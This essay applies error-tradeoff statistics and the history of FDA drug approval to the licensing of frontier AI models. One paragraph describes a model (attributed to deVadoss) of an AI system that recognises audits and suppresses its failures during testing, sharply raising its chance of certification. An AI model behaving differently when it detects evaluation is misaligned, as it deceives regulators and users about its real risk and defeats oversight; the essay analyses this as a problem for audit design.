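# False approvals and false rejections in licensing advanced AI before release

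## The two errors, and what happens when the evaluator cannot tell good from bad

Many products cannot legally go on sale until a regulator has reviewed the required tests and approved them for sale. This is usually called approval regulation, or licensing. In the United States, a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it markets a new medicine, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before airlines may carry passengers in a new design. Governments have begun to build or propose similar systems for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

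A licensing body can make two kinds of error. It makes a false approval when it licenses a product it should have refused, and a false rejection when it refuses, withdraws or greatly delays a product it should have allowed. Driving examiners make both errors. They pass some learners who will soon hurt someone, and they fail others who would have driven safely but were nervous during the test.

A driving examiner could avoid all false rejections by passing everyone, or all false approvals by failing everyone. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that a drug regulator could likewise reduce its rate of wrongly approved drugs to zero by rejecting every drug. To keep both errors rare, the examiner needs a test that separates good drivers from bad ones, and regulators of a new technology may not have an equivalent test.

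### Why "type I" and "type II" confuse

Statisticians call the two mistakes type I and type II errors. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may overturn. Rejecting the claim when it is true is a type I error, and failing to reject it when it is false is a type II error. Which of these counts as a false approval depends on which claim is the default.

In a drug trial, the default assumption is that the drug does nothing, so a type I error is approving a useless drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the term in that sense. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on software that monitors language model output for unsafe text, the labels are reversed. A type I error is raising the alarm over a safe output, and a type II error is missing an unsafe one. Advice to "cut type I errors" would therefore make the drug regulator stricter and the AI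 monitor more lenient.

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of hypothesis testing with Egon Pearson in papers of 1928 and 1933, did not tie the error labels to any particular default. His *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) reserves "first kind" for whichever error is more important to avoid, a choice he thought subjective. His example is a chemical tested on mice to see whether it causes cancer. The manufacturer most fears a false finding that the chemical is carcinogenic, and so takes "not carcinogenic" as the hypothesis to test. Someone who will eat the chemical would use the same mouse experiment to test the hypothesis "carcinogenic".

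In Neyman's scheme, the analyst first limits the rate of the first kind of error to a low level, such as 1% or 5%, and then makes the other error as rare as the data allow. Whoever picks the null hypothesis therefore decides who gets the benefit of the doubt. "False approval" and "false rejection" describe the outcome, so they keep their meaning whichever hypothesis the analyst tests.

### Where to set the threshold

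Signal detection theory gives the standard answer to how strict an evaluator should be. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, and psychologists still use it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. It applies to licensing with little change.

Suppose the evaluator reduces everything known about an applicant to a single score, where a higher score means more signs of danger. Safe applicants score 0 on average and dangerous ones score d on average. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. We call d the test's discriminating power. At d = 3 the two curves barely overlap, and at d = 0.5 they mostly overlap. For comparison, a conventional drug trial, with a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug and an 80% chance of passing a useful one, has a d of about 2.8.

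The base rate, p, is the share of applicants that are in fact dangerous. A is the harm of one false approval, R is the harm of one false rejection, and A divided by R is the cost ratio.

Now take an applicant with score x. Approving it does harm A if it is dangerous, and refusing it does harm R if it is safe. The evaluator should refuse when the expected harm of approving is the larger of the two:

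p × A × exp(−(x − d)²/2) > (1 − p) × R × exp(−x²/2)

The exponentials are the heights of the two bell curves at x. Dividing one by the other leaves exp(dx − d²/2), so the condition becomes

exp(dx − d²/2) > K, where K = (1 − p)R / (pA)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the decision threshold, t, above which the evaluator should refuse:

**t = d/2 + ln(K)/d**

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the same formula for an observer who must say whether a signal is present. The first term, d/2, is the midpoint between the two curves. The second term moves the threshold away from that midpoint. K is the loss from refusing everyone divided by the loss from approving everyone. When K is above 1, approving everyone would cause the smaller loss, and the threshold moves up in the applicants' favour; when K is below 1, it moves down.

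Landy's example of a hard case is airport baggage screening. Hardly any suitcase holds a bomb, which is a reason to wave bags through, but a missed bomb is a disaster and a needless search only an annoyance, which is a reason to open them. Anyone who licenses a product that is probably fine but might be catastrophic faces the same tradeoff. K combines both considerations in one number. People seem to be poor at doing this by instinct. Landy cites evidence that human observers set their thresholds badly when one of the two cases is rare.

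### What a weak test does to the best decision

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants (5%) are dangerous and the other 950 are safe, and that a false rejection causes a loss of 1 unit. The table gives the best threshold for a strong test and a weak one, first when a false approval causes a loss of 10 units and then when it causes a loss of 50.

| Cost of a false approval (A) | Discriminating power (d) | Best threshold (t) | False approvals, of dangerous applicants | False rejections, of safe applicants |
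|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.71 | 10% (5 of 50) | 4% (41 of 950) |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 85% (42 of 50) | 6% (59 of 950) |
| 50 | 3 | 1.18 | 3% (2 of 50) | 12% (114 of 950) |
| 50 | 0.5 | −1.69 | 1% (1 of 50) | 95% (906 of 950) |

If a false approval becomes five times as harmful, an evaluator using the strong test becomes somewhat stricter. An evaluator using the weak test switches from approving almost every applicant to refusing almost every one, even though the applicants and the evidence have not changed.

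This happens because the second term is divided by d. Doubling A shifts the threshold by 0.69/d, which is 0.23 when d is 3 and 1.39 when d is 0.5. A weak test gives the evaluator little reason to treat applicants differently, so the verdict depends on the evaluator's prior beliefs and on which mistake causes the greater loss. The turning point here is A = 19, where approving all 50 dangerous applicants would cause a loss of 950 units, the same as refusing all 950 safe ones.

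At d = 0.5 the shift from approving to refusing is still fairly gradual, and an evaluator at A = 19 would approve about 40% of the dangerous applicants and refuse about 40% of the safe ones. The shift gets sharper as the test gets worse. At d = 0.1, as A rises from 15 to 25, the best policy goes from approving 99% of all applicants to refusing more than 99%. Two experts could easily disagree by that much about the harm of a product nobody has used yet.

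Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, illustrate the effect with people walking through a cluttered room. In poor light they walk slowly, even though there is no more clutter than before and stepping on it hurts no more, because they can't tell floor from obstacle. The base rate and how harmful each kind of error is determine the direction of this bias, which grows as people become less able to see the difference.

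The two psychologists also found the pattern in the laboratory, where volunteers earned points by judging whether faces were angry. Those who were worse at telling the faces apart favoured one answer more strongly. This held in a group of 67 who were penalised more for missing an angry face and in a group of 75 who saw few angry faces. In both groups, the people closest to the calculated best response earned more. The correlations between skill and this bias were modest (0.26 and −0.48), and volunteers playing for points are very different from a government agency. Still, the result suggests that extreme behaviour under poor information need not reflect bad judgement.

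The approval rate is a bad guide for outsiders trying to tell whether a licensing body is engaged in rubber-stamping or blanket refusal. Rubber-stamping means approving nearly every application without a judgement that could have gone the other way. Blanket refusal means refusing nearly every application of a kind because the evaluator cannot tell the good from the bad. At A = 10, the evaluator with the strong test approves 914 of the 1,000 applicants and lets through 5 dangerous products, while the evaluator with the weak test approves 933 and lets through 42.

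The share of approved products that are dangerous is more informative. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) similarly distinguishes the chance that a useless drug wins approval from the chance that an approved drug is useless. Only the second depends on how many useless drugs apply. In the example, the strong test at A = 10 lowers the dangerous share from 5% of applicants to about 0.5% of approved products. The weak test lowers it only to 4.6%, so a licence based on that test tells a buyer almost nothing.

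Yang and colleagues define a matching figure for refusals, the share of refused drugs that work. Even with a good test, at A = 50 and d = 3, about 70% of refused applicants are safe, because safe applicants far outnumber dangerous ones. With the weak test the share is 95%, the same as among all applicants.

In the example, a weak test is hardly worth running. At A = 10, approving everyone causes a loss of 500 units per 1,000 applicants. The weak test cuts that to 484, and the strong test cuts it to 91. At A = 50, refusing everyone causes a loss of 950, which the weak test cuts to 942 and the strong test to 199. Neyman described an experiment with a 1% chance of a false alarm and only a 2% chance of detecting a large effect (a d of about 0.27), and judged it not worth performing. He complained that textbooks neglected this point and that researchers ran important experiments of this sort anyway.

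More data raises d only if each observation carries some information about the danger, however little. In the drug trials that Montazerhodjat and Lo describe, d grows with the square root of the number of patients, so raising it from 0.5 to 3 takes 36 times as many patients. But an evaluator who does not know what to measure can collect observations for years and stay near d = 0.

### What a clean record is worth

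Much of the evidence that reaches a regulator is a run of trials with no failures. By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If a product fails with probability f on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

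In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. Drug safety staff now use it for side effects that did not appear in the trials.

The upper limits given by the rule of three are often loose. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, but the rule of three puts the upper limit on its reaction rate at 1.8%, so the rate could still be twelve times that of the old agent. Lowering the limit to 0.15% would require 2,000 patients without a single reaction.

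The upper limit should not serve as a best estimate of the risk. Winkler and colleagues show that if the analyst starts from the belief that the new agent probably resembles the old one, the expected risk after 167 clean cases falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%, sixteen times lower than the limit calculated from the same patients without that belief. Choosing a starting assumption, or prior, that is supposed to favour no particular answer does not remove the problem. With only ten clean cases, the usual priors of this kind give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 24%. When the data are a string of zeros, the result depends mostly on the prior, as it does when a test is weak.

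Treating the ceiling as an estimate can also make a danger look smaller. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If her doctors had used the rule-of-three ceiling as the test's false-alarm rate, out of caution, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate gives 5.3%.

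Readers of safety studies often mistake a finding of no statistically significant hazard for evidence that no hazard exists, an error the European Environment Agency warns about. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Small groups of users are one problem. Three thousand trials without a failure put the upper limit on the overall failure rate at 0.1%. But if 1% of users differ from the rest in a way that matters, only about thirty of those trials represent them, and the upper limit for that group is 10%.

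An evaluator can approve a bad product if it behaves better under test than in use. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) models an AI system that can sometimes recognise an audit and fails less often when it does. Suppose a system fails in 2% of real uses, and the rule is to certify after 300 clean trials, enough to put the failure rate below 1%. If the system behaves normally throughout, its chance of passing is 0.2%. If it recognises every trial and avoids 95% of its usual failures there, its failure rate under test drops to 0.1% and its chance of passing rises to 74%. More trials of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test, not in real use. deVadoss proposes drawing the audit secretly from real traffic, so that the system has no test to recognise. That requires a product already in use, which is a problem for a regulator who must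 decide before release.

### What the model leaves out

The model allows only two verdicts, but real regulators can also wait for better evidence. In the example at A = 10, replacing the weak test with the strong one saves 393 units per 1,000 applicants. If all of them must wait for the strong test, waiting is worthwhile only when each safe applicant's loss from the delay is less than about two-fifths of the loss from an outright refusal. At A = 50 the limit is nearly four-fifths. So delay can be well worthwhile when the feared harm is large, but only if it raises d; otherwise it amounts to a false rejection of the safe applicants.

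Applicants also react to the rule. They choose what to submit, and deVadoss shows that a developer who declares the conditions for its own audit gains by skewing the declaration towards easy cases. Under his assumptions, no finite penalty removes this incentive completely, although a larger penalty limits the damage. Refused applicants can also reapply. If each attempt brings a fresh and independent test, a dangerous product with a 10% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of getting through within seven attempts. The difficulty of the test also affects the base rate, because an easy test attracts weak products, and one that nobody can pass may drive away careful developers as well as careless ones.

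Finally, the formula treats A and R as losses to society, but the person who applies it faces losses of their own. deVadoss's paper makes a point about incident reports that seems to me hard to escape. Suppose an AI system fails more often than the expensive human procedure that would replace it. A regulator judged only by the number of failures will always do at least as well by withdrawing the system, however much the replacement costs everybody else.

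Weak tests make this sort of distortion far more damaging. Suppose society's cost ratio is 10, and an agency takes the full blame for false approvals but feels only a fifth of the harm from false rejections. It will act on a ratio of 50. With the strong test in the table, it refuses 12% of safe applicants when it should refuse 4%, and with the weak test it refuses 95% when it should refuse 6%. An agency too close to the industry it licenses can err just as far in the other direction. If society's ratio is 50 and the agency counts only a fifth of the harm from false approvals, then with the weak test it approves 85% of dangerous applicants, while the right policy would approve about 1%.

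## Drug approval: how cautious the threshold is, and whose losses are seen

Critics of the FDA have argued for half a century that it gives far more weight to the harm from approving a bad drug than to the harm from rejecting a good one. The dispute goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that one of the agency's reviewers declined to approve.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

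Under a 1938 law, the FDA judged only whether a drug was safe, and a company could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought Merrell's evidence for thalidomide was thin, and each time she asked for more, the 60 days started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage on the drug. She then asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy, but the company could not. That November, doctors linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal, its German maker, stopped selling it. It had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Investigators later counted 17 affected children in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an experimental drug.

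Kelsey held up thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects. She knew that nobody had ruled them out, and she would have held up a harmless sedative with the same gap in its evidence for just as long. That delay would have done patients little harm, because doctors had other sedatives to prescribe.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his reform bill was in trouble when the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962. Congress passed a version of the bill that October. The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug works. Requiring proof that drugs work was an odd response to thalidomide, because it did work as a sedative and the old safety law had already kept it off the American market.

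The amendments require "substantial evidence" of efficacy. At the final stage, this usually means at least two well-controlled trials, each with several hundred to 3,000 patients (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014). If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, it has about one chance in 1,600 of passing two. A useful drug with an 80% chance of passing each trial passes both only 64% of the time.

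### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the first serious attempt to measure the losses caused by the 1962 amendments. American companies had introduced roughly 40 new chemical entities a year in the decade before 1962, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from the earlier years to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then estimated how many would have appeared without the new law. The estimate was about as many as before, so he attributed almost the whole drop to the amendments.

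Peltzman examined whether the drugs missing after the 1962 amendments were useless, in which case the fall in new drugs would have been good for patients. He reasoned that doctors learn over time which drugs work, so sales of useless ones should fade after launch. If the amendments had screened out many such drugs, sales of drugs launched after 1962 should have held up better than sales of those launched before, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more from going without good drugs than they had saved on bad ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

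Both steps can be disputed. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell abroad too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced no efficacy requirement. Over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The difference implies that the 1962 amendments had a large effect, but a considerably smaller one than Peltzman estimated. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain set up its own safety review after thalidomide.

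The second step assumes that doctors can tell which drugs work. Congress had passed the law because it doubted this, and later evidence supports that doubt. Expert panels reviewed the drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, and the agency eventually judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments kept useful drugs from patients, but sales figures could not show how many ineffective drugs they also kept out.

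### Visible and invisible victims

Milton and Rose Friedman used Peltzman's work in *Free to Choose* (1980) to argue that the FDA is bound to be too cautious. They reasoned that an official who approves another thalidomide will be on every front page, while one who refuses a drug that would have saved thousands of lives will hear from its manufacturer but not from the patients or their families, who never learn that the drug could have helped. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, made much the same point in 1974. He said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that there had been too many hearings about its approvals to count.

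This claim about what officials fear implies that they will be cautious everywhere. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a rival account in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation, which it must maintain at once with several audiences that want different things, among them Congress, scientists, drug companies, doctors, patients and the press. A bad approval damages the agency's reputation with most of them and is hard to undo without admitting a mistake, which explains much of its caution. But slowness can also damage its reputation if an important audience is paying attention.

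Carpenter's account therefore predicts that caution will vary by disease. In a 2002 statistical study of approval times, he found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient organisations and more press coverage. The Friedmans' argument in its simple form cannot explain this pattern.

AIDS is the best test of the two accounts, because its patients knew they were waiting for drugs. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early, after 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987 after a review of less than four months. The activist group ACT UP formed the same month, and in October 1988 about a thousand of its supporters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to other drugs. Later that month the agency issued rules to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. The protests were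 not the only pressure for these rules, since a White House task force on deregulation had asked for such rules that summer.

The Friedmans were right that visibility matters, since the FDA acted once people could name the victims of delay, but they wrongly assumed that these victims would always be invisible. Carpenter's theory also fits the timing better, because AZT won its quick approval before the protests, when doctors, the press and Congress were already watching. It explains why the agency kept demanding controlled trials, which its scientific audience cared about. Some activists came to care about them too. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve the HIV drug saquinavir early and to insist on a larger trial, because patients were taking new drugs without knowing whether they helped.

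Most diseases have no activist group like ACT UP. The Friedmans' prediction may still be more accurate for rare or quickly fatal illnesses, whose patients die before they can organise.

### A threshold for each disease

Neither account covers how cautious the FDA should be. Montazerhodjat and Lo, both then at MIT, tried to calculate this from the harm each disease does.

They assume that a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, with a 50% chance of each. Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to the side effects, and rejecting a useful one leaves each patient with the burden of the disease. To measure that burden, they add the number of deaths from the disease in a year to the years that patients live with disability, weighted by its severity, and divide the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. The disability weight is 0.005 for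 mild anaemia and 0.519 for the last phase of untreated cancer, and death counts as 1. The resulting burden is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which they use as the harm from side effects for every drug.

The trial itself also harms patients. If the drug is useless, those who receive it suffer its side effects, and if it works, each extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo put the loss from this delay, for each extra patient per arm, at 0.004% of what patients would lose if they never got the drug. For a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, that comes to 4%. They then look for the trial size and threshold that together minimize expected harm.

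For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each arm. In a trial of that size, a useless drug scores 0 on average and an effective one scores about 2.8. If false approvals and false rejections were equally harmful, the approval threshold would be halfway between these averages, at 1.42. But a false rejection does about ten times as much harm as a false approval, which lowers the threshold to 0.59. A useless drug will score above 0.59 by chance 27.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the customary threshold of 1.96.

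The table gives their results for six of the 25 diseases they studied, with the cost ratio (false approval divided by false rejection) that their severity figures imply.

| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Cost ratio | Patients per arm | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
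| Hypertensive heart disease | 185,000 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The severity figures are for 2010 and reflect the treatments available then, which is why the best threshold for HIV is close to the customary one. In 1987, when nearly everyone who developed AIDS died of it, the same method would have given a much looser threshold.

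For diabetes and prostate cancer, a 2.5% threshold looks too lax. Existing treatments already keep most of these patients alive, so they have less to gain from a new drug and about as much to lose from its side effects. But most of the gap between 2.5% and the best rate comes from the size of the trial. With so many patients, a long trial is worthwhile, and a trial of 2,414 per arm separates useful drugs from useless ones so well that the best false-positive rate would be 1.5% even if both kinds of error did equal harm. In a conventional trial of 1,150 per arm, the same formula gives a best rate of about 5% for a prostate cancer drug. So the customary threshold is too lax for prostate cancer only if companies also run trials about twice as large.

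Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards to find the disease for which a conventional trial would be best. Such a trial, with a 2.5% false-positive rate and an 85% chance of passing a useful drug, suits a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and about 15,000 patients. Using it means treating a false approval as about four times as harmful as a false rejection, a higher ratio than they find for any of the 25 diseases. This comparison is better evidence of excessive caution than the 27.9% figure, which depends heavily on the details for one disease.

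Leah Isakov joined Montazerhodjat and Lo for the version published in 2019, which instead gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

### Objections to the calculation

The model treats side effects crudely, using the same figure of 0.07 for every drug even though some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. By the paper's formulas, doubling this figure cuts the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to about 13%. Montazerhodjat and Lo reply that data from earlier trials could supply a figure for each drug, and that it is already pessimistic to assume every ineffective drug has side effects. Neither reply addresses drugs that work but also do great harm. The model counts no loss from approving a drug that works, so it would treat thalidomide as a correct approval.

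The estimate of benefits is also crude. It counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a useful drug, as if the drug would have cured patients, although the trial is designed to detect an improvement of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug removed a quarter of the burden, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would fall to about 7%.

The 50% prior matters just as much. Raising it to 60% moves the best rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the optimal trial is also smaller. Lowering it to 20% gives about 7%, and 10% gives about 4%, which is close to the customary threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo don't defend 50% as accurate, but argue that the FDA can best estimate a new drug's chances because it sees every company's applications. That is a good reason to let the agency set the prior, but the agency whose caution is in dispute would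 then choose the number that most affects the result.

A laxer threshold would also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. At a threshold of 27.9%, under the model's assumptions, about 22% of approved pancreatic cancer drugs would be useless. If only one in five submitted drugs worked, that share would rise to 53%. The usual response is to make early approval temporary or limited, as in the proposals for staggered approval and "adaptive licensing" that Montazerhodjat and Lo point to. Such schemes work only if somebody later runs the confirming trial and the agency acts on a bad result.

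None of this justifies a single threshold for all diseases, because every version of the calculation gives a laxer threshold for pancreatic cancer than for diabetes if the drugs are otherwise alike. But the method is much better for ranking diseases than for calculating the threshold for any one of them.

### Asking the patients

Disease statistics measure only indirectly what patients stand to lose. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, used the choices heart failure patients had made between imaginary implants with different risks and benefits. They calculated how much extra risk of death or complications the patients would accept for another year of life. Device makers and the FDA jointly funded the work and had staff on the team.

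The researchers then imagined an implant that gives patients one more year with marked limits on their physical activity, but raises the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the rate of complications by ten percentage points. For a trial with 600 patients in each arm, the best false-positive rate was 3.2%. This is close to the customary 2.5%, even though heart failure is a grave disease, because the device is dangerous and, by the patients' own valuation, a false approval did 3.5 times as much harm as a false rejection.

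The result depends heavily on the implant's assumed benefit and harm. If the implant gives 0.8 years instead of one, the best rate drops to 0.4%, and at 0.7 years patients would want the regulator to reject it without a trial. The difference between 0.8 years and one is about ten weeks, and a company planning a trial rarely knows its device's benefit that precisely. Halving the extra complications raises the rate to 7.7%.

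The patients also disagreed with each other. For a more risk-tolerant group, many of whom already had a cardiac device, the best rate was 9.4%. For a risk-averse group, rejecting the device without testing it was better. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest weighting such groups by their size. But risk-averse patients can turn down an approved device, whereas rejection denies it to everyone. This favours the laxer threshold, provided doctors tell patients how weak the evidence is.

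### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA took a step towards this way of thinking. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft that binds neither the agency nor companies, describes how a company may combine what was known before a trial with the trial's results to calculate the probability that a drug works. The agency had accepted such analyses before. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that uses gut bacteria to prevent a recurring bowel infection, after a final trial whose main analysis drew on data from an earlier trial.

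The draft offers companies several ways to define success, including keeping the false-positive rate at its usual level. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, explains why this fits badly when a trial borrows earlier data. Borrowing makes false positives rarer when the old data agree with the new, but can make them much more common when the two conflict. The usual standard is based on the worst case, which the earlier data have already made unlikely. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, describes how a company and the FDA can agree to drop that standard and judge the design by other measures, such as its probability of reaching the correct decision.

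The draft also allows criteria based on how much harm each type of error does, as Montazerhodjat and Lo had proposed. Witold Więcek (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, welcomed this passage but noted that it is a single generic paragraph, and doubted that anyone could plan a trial around it. Viele, whose firm designs Bayesian trials, thinks the difficulty is getting people to agree on the prior and on how to weigh benefits against risks. Experts differ and reviewers change jobs, yet two companies with similar drugs should face similar requirements. The draft is vague about how the agency would ensure this.

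A company that helps choose the prior has an obvious reason to choose an optimistic one. Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming and two colleagues raised this objection in the medical journal *JAMA*, warning that priors chosen by sponsors would make trials less objective. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, replied that a bad prior does give a bad answer, and that the remedy is to publish the prior and show the result without it. When a reader of his blog called the arrangement a conflict of interest, he pointed out that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect they expect to find. This is true, but guessing too large an effect usually makes a company's trial too small and more likely to fail, whereas an optimistic prior makes it more likely to succeed.

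The number of trials required may matter more than any of this. About five weeks after the draft appeared, the FDA said it would move more aggressively towards approving products on a single trial, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA's Drug, Biologics Centers Release Primary Bayesian Guidance*. If nothing else changed, going from two trials to one would make a useless drug 40 times as likely to pass, while raising the threshold from 2.5% to 27.9% would make it 11 times as likely.

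The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods covers how companies should argue for a drug, but not how the agency should decide. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) think the FDA should use the same methods for its own decisions (*FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*). They cite a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and sometimes approved a drug at a later review by reinterpreting the old evidence. They also cite a senior FDA official's refusal in February 2026 to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with the high-dose vaccines available to older people. The agency reversed the decision a week later, too soon for a new trial.

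## Drug approval under deadlines and on provisional evidence

Two changes in 1992 sped up FDA drug approvals. Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviews in return for committing to review deadlines, and the agency began to approve some drugs for serious diseases before anyone had shown that they help patients. Both changes reduced the losses from delay, and critics have blamed both for false approvals.

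### Deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays the FDA a fee, now more than $4 million, with each application, and the agency spends much of the money on reviewers. In return, the agency promises to decide 90% of applications within a target time, which is ten months for ordinary applications and six for priority ones. For wholly new drugs, that period begins after a two-month initial check. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

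No law forces the FDA to meet the target. A drug whose review runs late stays off the market, whereas under the 1938 law it would have gone on sale after 60 days. The FDA can also meet the deadline by refusing a drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the FDA would put its budget at risk if it kept missing its targets.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for the effects of this pressure in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline, and they compared drugs approved in the last two months before it with drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about four times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Because the counts were small, the odds ratio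 for withdrawals could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said that the agency's records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but moving three of the 13 drugs into the other group would make it statistically insignificant, so a few errors in the records could change the result.

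Even a solid correlation would not show that deadlines cause the problems. Reviewers can clear easy applications early, so more of the drugs approved near the deadline may be difficult ones, which may cause more trouble however long the review takes. Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that it ignored obvious differences between the drugs and contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and allowing for such differences, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

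Some of the best evidence comes from informal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. The same objection has some force here, since staff may leave their hardest cases until the end of the year, but it would have to hold for every kind of informal deadline in many countries. In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, they suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they go on sale.

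### Accelerated approval

For many diseases, a trial needs years to show whether patients on a drug live longer. Accelerated approval, which the FDA created in response to AIDS, lets a company rely instead on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the drug gets ordinary approval, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. Neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is, as the health department's inspector general points out in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), so the agency has no fixed decision threshold for these drugs.

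A surrogate can also miss a drug's harms. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found that it did not extend patients' lives. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, attribute this partly to deaths caused by the treatment.

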